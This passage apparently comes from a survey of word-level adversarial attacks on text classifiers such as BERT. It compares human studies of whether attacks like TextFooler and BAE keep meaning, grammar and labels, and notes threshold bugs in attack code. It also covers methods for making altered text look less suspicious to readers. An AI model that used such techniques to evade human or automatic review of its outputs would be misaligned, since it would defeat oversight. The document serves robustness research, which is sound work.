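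To choose a measure for s, Michel and colleagues had French and English speakers rate pairs of sentences from 0 (completely different, or one is meaningless) to 5 (the same meaning, and both well formed). Of the three automatic measures they tested, chrF, which counts the short runs of characters that two sentences share, correlated best with the ratings, at 0.59 for French and 0.50 for English. The correlations for BLEU, a more common measure that counts shared words and phrases, were 0.42 and 0.36.

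Michel and colleagues then tested three versions of an attack that changes three words per sentence. The first could use any word, the second only the ten nearest neighbours in the model's own word vectors, and the third only misspellings, mostly made by swapping letters. Against an LSTM that translated French into English, their average scores were about 1.00, 0.93 and 1.10 respectively. Only the misspellings consistently scored above 1 across languages and models. Michel and colleagues acknowledged that this result partly reflects the choice of measure, since a misspelled word shares most of its characters with the original and a synonym may share none. With a measure that accounts for synonyms, the neighbouring words preserved the source better than the misspellings in Czech and German, but not in French.

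In *Elephant in the Room*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020) judged six attacks on sentiment classifiers by whether the altered text fools the classifier, resembles the original, reads fluently and keeps its correct label. Only human readers judged whether the label still held. The attacks were TextFooler, the word-level version of HotFlip, and four that shift a text's word vectors in a direction that makes the classifier more likely to err, then pick the real words nearest to the shifted vectors.

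An attack can seem to preserve the text well because it barely lowers the classifier's accuracy, so Xu and colleagues tuned each attack until accuracy had fallen to roughly the same level. Three of the vector-shifting attacks tended to produce word salad, and a BERT model trained to recognise acceptable sentences rated some of it as very acceptable. Xu and colleagues therefore measured fluency with a language model's probabilities instead.

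Crowd workers then judged 50 examples from each of the three best attacks at two levels of damage. The third attack was TYC, the best of the vector-shifting group. These are the results for short Yelp reviews after the attacks had lowered an LSTM's accuracy from 97% to about 75%:

| Readers' judgment | Originals | TextFooler | HotFlip | TYC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural to read | 72% | 74% | 48% | 28% |
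| Bad paraphrase of the original | n/a | 19% | 81% | 91% |
| Same sentiment as the original | 86% | 69% | 57% | 33% |
| Opposite sentiment | 6% | 21% | 27% | 33% |

Xu and colleagues concluded that the attacks "cheat" by flipping the sentiment of the text. TextFooler did this in about a fifth of the examples, though with only 50 examples the margin of error is around 11 percentage points. HotFlip did it in 40% of cases at the lower level of damage, where it could change only one word and fooled the classifier on about 4% of reviews. In many of those reviews, one word was probably enough to reverse the opinion.

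### What readers and a grammar checker found

TextFooler, which came out best in that comparison, and the genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues were the two attacks that Morris and colleagues examined. Morris and colleagues ran TextFooler against BERT on IMDB, Yelp and one-sentence film reviews (MR), and the genetic attack against an LSTM on IMDB. They then checked whether the results preserved meaning, were grammatical and looked suspicious, which covered three of their four types of constraint.

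Morris and colleagues thought earlier studies had asked raters about meaning in the wrong way. People tend to call two long texts "similar" if they differ by only a few words, even when those words change the meaning. Morris and colleagues therefore showed crowd workers the two versions side by side, with the differences highlighted, and asked whether they agreed that "the changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning", on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Ten workers rated each of 100 successful examples per attack and dataset, and an attack had to average at least 4 ("agree") to pass.

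TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70. One original review says that Mick Jagger, Tom Stoppard and the director Michael Apted "deliver a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride". In TextFooler's version, they deliver "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

The threshold of 4 is a convention, and the workers often disagreed. On average, only about five of the ten chose the most common answer. Still, both attacks scored well below 4. The ratings are less informative about labels, because a reader may think a change alters a review's meaning and still give the review the same label. A rating below 4 therefore does not show that BERT's new answer was right.

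In the suspicion test, workers saw a shuffled mix of original MR sentences and ones altered by TextFooler, and guessed which ones a computer had altered. They were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. They identified 57% of the altered sentences and wrongly flagged 19% of the originals. Some alterations were easy to spot, such as "Gargantuan character interaction" for "Great character interaction". Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025) later studied this criterion separately in *Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts*.

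For grammar, Morris and colleagues used LanguageTool, an open-source proofreading program with thousands of handwritten rules for English. They give four figures that are easy to confuse:

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 39% | How many more errors the checker found in the altered texts than in the originals |
| 50% | Share of TextFooler's altered texts with more errors than their originals |
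| 32% | The same share for the genetic attack |
| 38% | Share of alterations that introduce errors, as given in the paper's summary |

The 38% figure is the average of TextFooler's rates on five datasets, which ranged from 20.1% on the entailment dataset MultiNLI to 61.2% on Yelp. Long reviews give the attack more words to replace, and each replacement can introduce an error.

Many of the errors were ones people rarely make. Across 3,115 examples, cases of "a" before a plural, as in "a grates, lanky flick", rose from 20 to 294. Wrong verb forms after words like "can't", as in "i can't compares", rose from 25 to 328. TextFooler's part-of-speech check doesn't catch these errors.

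### TFAdjusted

Morris and colleagues then built TFAdjusted, which searches in the same way as TextFooler but applies stricter constraints:

- The old and new words must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 in the counter-fitted embeddings.
- The old and new texts must have a sentence similarity of at least 0.98.
- LanguageTool must find no new grammatical errors.

Morris and colleagues used crowd workers' judgments to set both thresholds. For the first, workers saw pairs of words and judged whether replacing one with the other generally preserves the meaning of a sentence. Morris and colleagues grouped the answers by cosine similarity and chose a threshold of 0.9. They then applied this limit and generated altered texts at five sentence thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99. At 0.98, workers on average agreed that the meaning was preserved. Morris and colleagues computed sentence similarity with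 a version of BERT trained for the purpose, whereas TextFooler used USE, so the two sentence thresholds are on different scales.

These are the results against BERT:

| | IMDB | Yelp | MR | SNLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning rating, TextFooler | 3.41 | 3.05 | 3.37 | n/a | n/a |
| Meaning rating, TFAdjusted | 4.06 | 3.94 | 4.18 | n/a | n/a |
| Attack success rate, TextFooler | 85.0% | 93.2% | 86.6% | 94.5% | 95.1% |
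| Attack success rate, TFAdjusted | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% | 7.2% | 14.8% |

The meaning ratings rose to about 4, though the rating for Yelp fell just short of the threshold. Workers still identified altered sentences better than chance, but their accuracy fell from 69.2% to 58.8%. The measured rate of new grammatical errors necessarily fell to zero because the same program filtered and counted them, and it misses some errors. But the attack success rate fell by at least 71 percentage points on every dataset, because most of TextFooler's successes had depended on changes that the stricter rules forbid.

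On ten randomly chosen MR reviews, TextFooler fooled BERT nine times and TFAdjusted once. Some of the examples excluded by the stricter constraints were plainly bad. In one, "hardly memorable" became "just memorable", and in another, a story "powerful enough to leave the screen sizzling" became "pompous enough". But the constraints also excluded a reasonable substitution, in which "this could be a passable date film" became "a presentable date film". That change moved BERT from 99.1% confidence that the review was negative to 86.6% confidence that it was positive. TFAdjusted failed to fool BERT on that review.

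In its one success, TFAdjusted changed "some clever bits" to "some clever traits" in a mixed review. BERT had labelled the original negative with only 60.8% confidence, so a small change was enough to flip the label.

Morris and colleagues also removed the constraints one at a time to see which mattered most:

| Constraint removed | Yelp | IMDB | MR | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 13.9% | 10.6% | 7.2% |
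| Grammar checker | 5.8% | 15.0% | 11.6% | 9.0% |
| Sentence similarity | 22.9% | 45.0% | 28.7% | 31.2% |
| Word similarity | 74.6% | 87.1% | 52.9% | 69.8% |

The limit on word similarity accounted for most of the drop in the attack's success rate. Without it, the attack succeeded on 87.1% of IMDB reviews, slightly more than the original TextFooler, although every altered text still had to pass the grammar checker and reach a sentence similarity of 0.98. A very high sentence similarity threshold therefore does little on its own to protect a long review.

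### Separating the search from the rules

To compare attacks fairly, researchers had to change one part of an attack and keep the rest fixed, which was slow and error-prone by hand. Morris and colleagues note in their paper on the TextAttack library that some attacks had no public code, that papers left out small details that affected results, and that each group tested on different texts and victim models.

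The library splits every attack into a goal function, a transformation, a set of constraints and a search method. At its release it covered 16 published attacks, six of which look like this:

| Attack | Transformation | Main constraints | Search method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic | Counter-fitted embeddings | Share of words changed, language-model score, word-vector distance | Genetic |
| PWWS | WordNet synonyms | None | Greedy, by saliency |
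| Sememes and swarm | HowNet | None | Particle swarm |
| TextFooler | Counter-fitted embeddings | Word-vector distance, part of speech, USE similarity | Greedy, by word ranking |
| BAE | BERT, word hidden | Part of speech, USE similarity | Greedy, by word ranking |
| BERT-Attack | BERT, word visible | Share of words changed, USE similarity | Greedy, by word ranking |

The goal of all six attacks is to produce any wrong label, and none may replace function words. A researcher can swap one part for another, for instance by running the genetic search under TextFooler's constraints. Changing only the goal turns an attack on a classifier into an attack on a translation model.

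Morris and colleagues used this to find out why TextFooler had a higher published success rate than the genetic attack. They ran both searches against BERT on 1,000 MR sentences, first with TextFooler's constraints and then with TFAdjusted's:

| Constraints | Search | Attack success rate | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Greedy | 91.1% | 18.9% | 77 |
| TextFooler | Genetic | 95.0% | 17.2% | 3,226 |
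| TFAdjusted | Greedy | 10.6% | 11.1% | 27 |
| TFAdjusted | Genetic | 12.0% | 11.0% | 4,432 |

(The 91.1% is higher than the 86.6% they report elsewhere for TextFooler on MR, and they don't explain the difference.)

Under equal constraints, the genetic search succeeded slightly more often than TextFooler's greedy search but needed over 40 times as many queries. TextFooler's advantage in the original comparison had therefore come from its looser constraints. Changing the constraints shifted the success rate by about 80 percentage points, while changing the search method shifted it by no more than four.

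Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, extended the comparison to more search methods and to three sources of candidates, each with its own fixed constraints. They set the similarity thresholds at 0.9. One of the methods was beam search, which HotFlip had used. These are some of the success rates against BERT on Yelp:

| Search method | Embeddings | WordNet | HowNet | Queries with embeddings |
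|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, words in random order | 29.9% | 53.9% | 72.3% | 61 |
| Greedy, words ranked by deletion | 33.7% | 54.3% | 91.9% | 189 |
| Genetic | 37.6% | 62.1% | 89.3% | 5,098 |
| Beam search (eight texts at a time) | 42.7% | 67.3% | 95.6% | 5,546 |
| Particle swarm | 47.2% | 74.9% | 96.6% | 20,279 |

For any of these search methods, the choice of candidates and constraints made a larger difference than a better search would have. Part of that difference comes from the constraints, because only the candidates from embeddings had to meet a word-similarity limit. Under that limit, the search method hardly mattered on SNLI's short sentences. Every method, including the one that took words in random order, succeeded on between 18% and 20% of the pairs.

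The genetic search looks worse in this larger comparison. It used more queries than beam search in 11 of 15 combinations of model, texts and candidates, and had a higher success rate in only one. Yoo and colleagues recommend greedy search with word ranking when texts are long or time is limited, and beam search or a particle swarm otherwise.

They also criticise earlier comparisons, above all the one between the genetic attack and the Metropolis-Hastings attack, which had no constraint on meaning.

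### Thresholds on paper and in code

Researchers can only hold attacks to the same constraints if they know what those constraints were. The people who rebuilt TextFooler for TextAttack found that the TextFooler paper gives a minimum cosine similarity of 0.7 between a word and its replacement, but the released code used 0.5.

The sentence threshold was more confusing. TextFooler's code measures the angle θ between the USE vectors of two texts and turns it into a similarity. The usual formula is 1 − θ/π, but the programmers forgot to divide by π. With a nominal threshold of 0.5, the code therefore required

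1 − θ ≥ 0.5, so θ ≤ 0.5 radians, so cosine ≥ cos(0.5) ≈ 0.878

With the division in place, the same threshold would have required

1 − θ/π ≥ 0.5, so θ ≤ π/2 radians, so cosine ≥ 0

A minimum cosine of 0 would have let nearly everything through, so the mistake made the check much stricter. TextAttack keeps the code's behaviour and writes the limit as 1 − 0.5/π ≈ 0.841 on the correct angular scale. The figures 0.5, 0.841 and 0.878 all describe the same limit.

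Two other features weakened the check further. TextAttack's version skips texts shorter than 15 words, which exempts most SNLI hypotheses. It also follows TextFooler's printed algorithm in comparing each new text with the previous version rather than with the original. Each replacement can turn the vector by up to 0.5 radians. In the worst case, two replacements in the same stretch of text reduce the cosine with the original to cos(1.0) ≈ 0.54, and three reduce it to cos(1.5) ≈ 0.07.

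Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) measured how much this matters in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*. The library's version of TextFooler fooled BERT on 85.0% of news items and 90.5% of short Yelp reviews. Without any sentence check, the rates were 88.8% and 91.4%, so the check had blocked few attacks. When they compared each text with the original, using the same thresholds, the rates fell to 25.0% and 49.2%.

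BAE has a similar problem. If its code also lacks the division by π, as TextAttack's developers assume, its stated minimum of 0.8 allows an angle of at most 0.2 radians, which is a cosine of about 0.980. The developers converted the limit to an angular similarity of 1 − 0.2/π ≈ 0.936, as they had for TextFooler, but the library applies it as a cosine. The library also compares each text with the original, although BAE's author had suggested comparing it with the previous version.

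The library's BAE is therefore looser than the original code at each step, but it doesn't let the changes accumulate. Hauser and colleagues found that this version fooled BERT on only 14.3% of news items and 31.5% of Yelp reviews. Garg and Ramakrishnan's results imply a success rate of about 67% on single Yelp sentences. The texts and victim models differ, so the threshold may not explain the whole gap. Still, anyone who uses the library's BAE as a baseline is testing a different attack from the published one.

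The TextAttack library now gives BERT-Attack 8 candidates per word by default instead of the published 48, because the full version was too slow, according to the library's documentation.

Limits on word-vector similarity sometimes have to be converted before they can be compared. The genetic attack sets a maximum distance of 0.5 between word vectors, while TextFooler sets a minimum cosine similarity of 0.5. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is 2 − 2cos(θ). Morris and colleagues give the genetic attack's limit as a minimum cosine similarity of 0.75, which is correct if the 0.5 is a squared distance. If it is an ordinary distance, the minimum is 0.875. Both values are stricter than TextFooler's.

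### Valid changes below the threshold

Hauser and colleagues agreed that the published attacks were too lenient, but they objected that Morris and colleagues had set their similarity thresholds, 0.9 and 0.98, at the values where people agree on average that a change preserves the meaning. In Hauser and colleagues' own survey, changes with higher similarity were more likely to be valid, but readers also accepted some with lower scores. A strict threshold rejects these along with the invalid changes. The swap of "passable" for "presentable" may be a valid change rejected in this way.

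The low success rate of TFAdjusted therefore understates how often a sound substitution can fool BERT. To see how much depends on the exact values, Hauser and colleagues ran TextFooler with several less strict pairs of thresholds, always comparing the USE vectors with those of the original text:

| Minimum word cosine | Minimum USE cosine | AG's News | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 25.0% | 49.2% |
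| 0.7 | 0.85 | 22.5% | 42.6% |
| 0.7 | 0.90 | 11.6% | 25.2% |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 7.5% | 11.1% |

The success rate on Yelp ranges from 11% to 49% across thresholds that a reasonable person might choose. All of these rates are far below the original attack's 90%, so the choice of threshold affects how large the drop is more than whether there is one. Looser thresholds also let bad substitutions back in, and the success rate alone doesn't show how many of the extra examples are valid.

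All of these figures also come from one family of attacks, which replaces single words with their neighbours in the counter-fitted embeddings. Morris and colleagues concluded that models were fairly robust to this kind of synonym substitution when it preserved meaning and grammar. They left open how robust BERT would be to whole-sentence paraphrases held to the same standard.

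## What human readers made of the examples, 2021–2025

Morris and colleagues collected readers' ratings for two attacks. In later studies, readers saw texts from many more attacks and answered different questions: whether a single replacement keeps the meaning, whether the text still deserves its label, and whether a computer seems to have tampered with it. The answers seem contradictory at first. In one study, readers gave TextFooler's texts the correct label 86% of the time, while another study estimated that only 4% of TextFooler's texts kept their meaning.

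### Judging one replacement at a time

The 4% comes from Hauser and colleagues, who ran TextFooler, PWWS, BERT-Attack and BAE against BERT on news items and short Yelp reviews. For each attack, crowd workers judged 100 word replacements from the successful examples as word pairs alone, and another 100 within an 11-word stretch of text. In the second task, workers saw the original and altered text one above the other, with the changed word highlighted. They rated their agreement that "the change preserves the meaning of the text fragment" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), where 5 meant "somewhat agree".

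| Attack | Average, words alone | Above 5, words alone | Average, in context | Above 5, in context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.88 | 22% | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | 3.83 | 21% | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.27 | 4% | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | 1.64 | 0% | 1.85 | 3% |

PWWS's scores dropped the most when the workers saw the context, probably because it doesn't check which sense of a word the text uses. BAE's replacements scored close to the bottom of the scale in both tasks.

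Most attacks change several words, so Hauser and colleagues needed a way to get from single replacements to whole texts. They called an attack valid only if every replacement in it is valid, and estimated the share of valid attacks as

P(valid attack) ≈ Σᵢ p(i) · vⁱ

Here p(i) is the share of successful attacks that change exactly i words, and v is the share of single replacements that readers accept. For TextFooler, v is 0.24, so an attack is valid 24% of the time with one change, 5.8% with two and 1.4% with three. Suppose that 10% of successful attacks change one word, 20% change two and 70% change three. The formula gives 0.1 × 0.24 + 0.2 × 0.058 + 0.7 × 0.014, so about 4.5% of these attacks are valid.

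Using the actual numbers of changes, Hauser and colleagues estimated that about 4% of successful attacks were valid for TextFooler, slightly less for PWWS, under 2% for BERT-Attack and around 1% for BAE. They concluded that 96% to 99% of the successful attacks were invalid.

### Is the estimate too low?

The formula treats the replacements in a text as independent, each with the same 24% chance of being valid. Hauser and colleagues admit that this is false but think the error makes the attacks look better than they are, for two reasons. First, readers probably become less willing to accept a text as the number of changes grows. Second, all the attacks except PWWS choose the last replacement for its similarity to the original, so the earlier ones must be worse than average. Unequal chances do lower the product. Three replacements with chances of 12%, 12% and 48% still average 24%, but all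 three are valid only 0.7% of the time, half of what the formula gives.

Other departures from independence would raise the estimated share of valid attacks. When an attack makes only one change, that change is also the last, so it was picked for similarity and should have a better than 24% chance of being valid. These short attacks account for much of the total. Good replacements may also cluster, because some texts have many words with close synonyms and others have none. If the chance were 48% in half of the texts and zero in the rest, 5.5% of attacks with three changes would be valid instead of 1.4%.

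In *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks*, Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022) checked meaning directly by asking people to compare whole texts. They ran TextFooler against versions of RoBERTa and showed five annotators, all native speakers or certified at the highest level of English, up to 100 pairs of original and altered texts per collection. The annotators rated how similar the two meanings were from 1 to 4, ignoring typos and grammar, and an average of 2.5 or more counted as similar. The last column below divides the second figure by the first.

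| Texts | Attack success rate | Success rate with meaning kept | Share of successes that kept the meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence film reviews | 96.4% | 41.5% | 43% |
| Tweets, hate speech | 69.1% | 27.0% | 39% |
| Tweets, offensive language | 75.4% | 20.4% | 27% |
| Yelp reviews | 90.5% | 7.2% | 8% |

For short texts, these shares are many times higher than 4%. For the much longer Yelp reviews, the share is close to Hauser and colleagues' estimate. The two standards differ, since a reader can find two texts similar overall and still object to one of the words. But the formula probably overstates the failure rate on short texts. Even under the more generous standard, in all four collections most of TextFooler's successful attacks changed the meaning.

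### Can people find valid substitutions?

If most published examples are bad, good ones may be rare or nonexistent. Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, tested this by having people write the attacks. They gave 43 crowd workers four IMDB film reviews each to alter. The workers could replace single words but not add or delete any. After each change they saw how a RoBERTa classifier's prediction had moved, and the interface coloured each word by its influence on the prediction. They had already practised on three easier tasks, and the instructions for this one required them to keep the meaning and grammar intact.

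In one practice task, which had no such requirement, the workers fooled the classifier on 86% of reviews. With the requirement, they fooled it on 49%. Academic researchers with experience in the field did worse than the crowd workers.

Mozes and colleagues then ran four algorithms on the same reviews and had other people rate all the results. One group of 120 rated sentiment from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive), and another 120 rated naturalness. Both groups read each review without the original beside it. In the table below, the fourth column multiplies the success rate by the share that kept its sentiment, and the last column gives the average number of queries for successful examples that kept their sentiment.

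| Attacker | Attack success rate | Sentiment kept | Both, per 100 reviews | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 28 | 11 |
| Genetic | 38.2% | 86% | 33 | 3,558 |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 35 | 293 |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 92 | 515 |
| Sememes and swarm | 100% | 82% | 82 | 140,956 |

(These shares may be slightly flattering, because Mozes and colleagues left out 80 texts whose average sentiment rating was exactly 3. People's 11 queries also exclude those that the interface used to colour the words.)

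The workers had clear instructions to preserve the meaning, yet 42% of their successful examples no longer had the original sentiment. The task may have encouraged this, because the easiest way to change a sentiment classifier's output is to soften the sentiment. Compared with the originals, the naturalness of successful examples fell by an average of 0.50 points for people and 0.67 for TextFooler, and none of the differences in naturalness between people and algorithms was statistically significant.

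TextFooler found valid attacks for about nine in ten long reviews, if validity means that readers still give the text its correct label. The study provides little evidence on validity in the stricter sense that every replacement preserves the meaning, because the raters never compared a review with its original. One reviewer marvelled that big stars had joined "one of the dullest movies" ever. TextFooler changed "dullest" to "neatest", which turned the complaint into praise. Readers still gave the full review a sentiment rating of 1.0, the lowest possible, because the rest of it was scathing.

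Better substitutions could exist despite people's low success rate, since nobody can try thousands of combinations by hand. Results from Herel and colleagues suggest that some do. They combined TFAdjusted, the strict version of TextFooler, with their own sentence encoder, and the resulting attack fooled RoBERTa on 12.6% of one-sentence film reviews. The rate fell to 11.8% after they discounted examples whose meaning had changed, according to annotators. Substitutions that fool the model and keep the meaning are therefore uncommon in short texts, at least with this attack.

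### Nine attacks, 378 readers

Dyrmishi and colleagues ran the largest of these studies. Of their 378 participants, 200 came from a crowdsourcing platform and the rest from university networks, LinkedIn and similar channels. The texts were film and service reviews of at most 50 words, which nine attacks from the TextAttack library had altered to fool DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT.

The questionnaire had three parts. In the first, each participant saw five altered and five original texts, one at a time in random order. For each text, they labelled the sentiment positive or negative, said whether the text was grammatical, rated how clear its meaning was and decided whether it was "written by a human" or "computer-altered". If they chose "computer-altered", they marked the words they suspected. In the second part, they saw four more altered texts and learned how many words had changed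 in each. In the third, they saw those four texts again beside the originals and rated whether the meaning had stayed the same, from 1 (no) to 4 (yes).

| Attack | Correct label | Suspected of alteration | Clarity (1–4) | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 88.8% | 21.4% | 3.44 | n/a |
| Improved genetic | 87.5% | 59.1% | 2.70 | 2.58 |
| Greedy search of Kuleshov and colleagues | 86.8% | 63.9% | 2.71 | 2.09 |
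| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.72 | 2.47 |
| Faster genetic | 84.2% | 46.5% | 3.06 | 2.67 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.26 | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.40 | 2.07 |
| Sememes and swarm | 63.5% | 68.5% | 2.34 | 1.99 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 2.64 | 1.70 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 2.88 | 1.70 |
| All altered texts | 71.86% | 60.33% | 2.60 | 2.11 |

Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that readers would put 28% of the altered texts in a different class from the original. This slightly overstates the attacks' effect, because readers also disagreed with the official label on 11% of the unaltered texts. The attacks therefore lowered agreement with the label by about 17 percentage points. For BAE and CLARE, agreement fell by 33 points to 55.4%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing between two labels.

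The source of the replacement words seems to explain most of this pattern. TextFooler, the greedy search and the genetic attacks choose neighbours in counter-fitted embeddings, which keep antonyms apart. Readers labelled their texts nearly as accurately as the originals. The five attacks that did significantly worse take their words from WordNet, HowNet or a masked language model. BAE and CLARE, which had the lowest share of correct labels, hide the original word before proposing a new one.

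TextFooler's scores for labels and meaning seem inconsistent because they measure different things. A sentiment label has two values, and most bad synonyms don't reverse it. In one film review, TextFooler replaced "ride" with "motorbike", which ruined the meaning but not the sentiment. A reader can ignore that change when choosing between positive and negative, but not when judging whether the meaning survived.

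CLARE's results were almost the opposite. Its texts had the second-highest clarity score of the nine attacks when participants read them alone, but tied with BAE's for the lowest score on meaning when shown beside the originals. Readers were also less suspicious of BAE's and CLARE's texts than of TextFooler's. Their replacements tend to fit the sentence, so only someone who knows the original can tell that the meaning has changed.

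### How suspicious the texts look

Participants in the Dyrmishi study suspected that 60% of the altered texts and 21% of the originals had been altered. They suspected 87% of the altered texts with the lowest clarity score, but only 26% of those with the highest. In the texts they suspected, they picked out 45% of the changed words. When the questionnaire told them how many words to look for, they found 52%. People with professional but not native English were the most suspicious group, at 65%, compared with 57% for native speakers. The groups hardly differed in how well they labelled the texts.

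Bad grammar seems to make readers suspicious, although Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that grammar doesn't explain suspicion. They report that readers were less likely to suspect a text if they thought it contained errors. But the question was "Does the text respect grammar rules?", and readers suspected 45% of the texts for which they answered "yes" and 73% of those for which they answered "no". The most likely explanation is that the analysis counted "yes" as a report of errors. That would also explain why CLARE seems to have the most errors when readers see its texts alone (54%) but the fewest new errors when they can also see the original (16%), while BERT-Attack shows the reverse.

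Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025), in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, objected to the yes-or-no question. A missing letter might be a person's typo, whereas "usa childish comedies" in place of "american teen comedies" is hard to explain innocently. They therefore asked crowd workers to rate one-sentence film reviews on a scale:

- 1: very confident that a human wrote it, with no computer alteration
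- 2: probably written by a human, with no alteration
- 3: uncertain
- 4: probably altered by a computer
- 5: very confident that a computer altered it

The workers knew that an algorithm had altered some of the sentences to fool another computer system, but not how many. In fact four in five were altered, by TextFooler, BAE, a faster version of the genetic attack, or a character-level attack that introduces typos. The 3,715 ratings produced these averages and shares:

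| Texts | Average suspicion | Rated 4 or 5 | Rated 2 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 2.05 | 17% | 61% |
| Genetic | 2.23 | 21% | 66% |
| TextFooler | 2.24 | 21% | 65% |
| Typos | 2.55 | 30% | 76% |
| BAE | 2.68 | 35% | 75% |
| All altered texts | 2.42 | 27% | 71% |

All the average ratings were on the human side of the scale. Readers did not find examples from the genetic attack or TextFooler significantly more suspicious than the originals, although both differences were close to significant.

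To compare their results with the 60% in the Dyrmishi study, Tonni and colleagues had to decide which ratings count as suspicion. If only ratings of 4 and 5 count, readers suspected 27% of the altered texts, which Tonni and colleagues consider far too low. If ratings of 2 and above count, the share is 71%, which they consider closer. But the second cut-off also makes 61% of the original reviews suspicious, compared with 21% in the Dyrmishi study, and it counts "probably written by a human" as suspicion. The gap between altered and original texts is 10 percentage points under either cut-off, compared with 39 in the Dyrmishi study.

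The difference in gaps is harder to explain than the difference in levels. The mix of texts may account for some of it. Workers who see mostly altered sentences, some with obvious typos, may stop noticing an awkward synonym. In the Dyrmishi study, half of the texts in the first part were originals, and participants answered questions about grammar and clarity just before deciding whether a computer had been involved. Tonni and colleagues also found BAE more suspicious than TextFooler, the reverse of the Dyrmishi study's ranking, and say they don't know why.

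Readers also disagreed with each other. Of 315 sentences that three workers rated, all three gave the same score to only 43. Genuine reviews can also look altered to readers. In the data from Morris and colleagues, five of ten workers thought that a computer had altered a genuine review that described "a formula family tearjerker told with a heavy irish brogue".

Tonni and colleagues tested whether expectations mattered by telling a new set of workers that altered sentences outnumbered the originals. Average suspicion rose from 2.42 to 2.64 for the altered texts and from 2.05 to 2.42 for the originals. The warning did not make workers better at telling the two apart, and the attacks' ranking by suspicion changed little.

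Human suspicion ratings were almost unrelated to eleven automatic scores of a text's similarity to its original, with correlations from −0.14 to 0.02. Tonni and colleagues therefore trained a model to predict the suspicion ratings, reaching a correlation of 0.52, and made TextFooler reject candidates that the model scored above 2.5. They then selected 23 sentences that the model had rated as especially suspicious and asked five workers per sentence whether the old or new version seemed more human. Most chose the new version for 18 of the sentences. The sample is small and favours the method, and the workers did not judge whether the new versions kept the meaning of the original reviews.

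### Why the figures differ

TextFooler appears in every study, so its results show how much the figures depend on the method:

| Study | Texts | What readers saw | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | One-sentence film reviews | Both versions | Similar, ambiguous or dissimilar | 0.91 out of 1 |
| Morris and colleagues | One-sentence film reviews | Both, differences highlighted | Whether the changes preserve the meaning | 3.37 out of 5 |
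| Herel and colleagues | One-sentence film reviews | Both versions | Whether the meanings are similar | 43% similar |
| Hauser and colleagues | News and Yelp reviews | One change in an 11-word stretch | Whether the change preserves the meaning | 24% above "somewhat agree" |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | Reviews of up to 50 words | Both versions | Whether the meaning is preserved | 2.47 out of 4 |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | Reviews of up to 50 words | Altered version only | Positive or negative | 85.9% correct |
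| Mozes and colleagues | Full IMDB reviews | Altered version only | Sentiment from 1 to 5 | 93% kept |

Morris and colleagues had blamed the high ratings in earlier studies on questions about similarity. Amazon's crowdsourcing site offers a ready-made form with such a question. Hauser and colleagues asked a better question, but in a trial run many workers still agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserves the meaning of a sentence, apparently because they judged whether both words fit the same context. Hauser and colleagues then added an explanation with an example, and rejected workers who gave strange answers to test pairs such as "help" and "hindrance".

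Wording can't be the whole explanation, though, because Jin et al. and Herel et al. both asked about similarity, on the same kind of text, and got very different answers. Jin et al. used two judges per item and attacked an LSTM, while Herel et al. used five annotators and attacked RoBERTa. Nobody has yet asked the same readers both questions about the same examples, so the size of the wording effect is unknown.

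A long review repeats its opinion, which protects its label. Both studies used the TextAttack version of BAE, so this repetition probably explains much of the gap between BAE's 82% on full IMDB reviews and its 55.4% on texts of up to 50 words. But an attack can damage more words in a long review, which may be why so few Yelp reviews passed the similarity test of Herel and colleagues. Ratings of long texts are also less reliable. In *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Meng and Wattenhofer, 2020), workers shown two identical texts gave an average similarity rating of 4.96 out of 5 for short news items but only 4.13 for IMDB reviews. An average rating of 4 for long altered reviews may therefore be close to the highest achievable.

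The choice of examples also affects the results. To study the effect of the number of changes, Dyrmishi and colleagues sampled texts from every level up to 40% of words changed, so more than three quarters of the TextFooler texts in the first part of their questionnaire had over 20% of their words replaced. When Jin and colleagues attacked BERT on one-sentence reviews, the average was 16.7%. Suspicion rose with the share of changed words, so the 60% is probably higher than it would be for the attacks' ordinary output. The share of correct labels didn't depend on the number of changes, which makes the 72% easier to generalise to other reviews.

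This finding may not generalise to other tasks. None of these studies had readers judge entailment pairs, where a single noun can decide the correct answer. In the BERT-Attack developers' own human study, readers' accuracy had fallen much further on such pairs than on film reviews.

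## Why automatic checks accept changed meanings

Most of the attacks in these studies checked meaning automatically, but readers still rejected much of what passed. Chiang and Lee examined the attacks' components to find out why. They mainly used a public collection of examples that the TextAttack library produced from 7,600 news items, and sorted the replaced words by rule instead of asking readers. They found faults in the lists of candidate words and in all three common filters, which check word similarity, sentence similarity and grammar.

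### Candidates that are not synonyms

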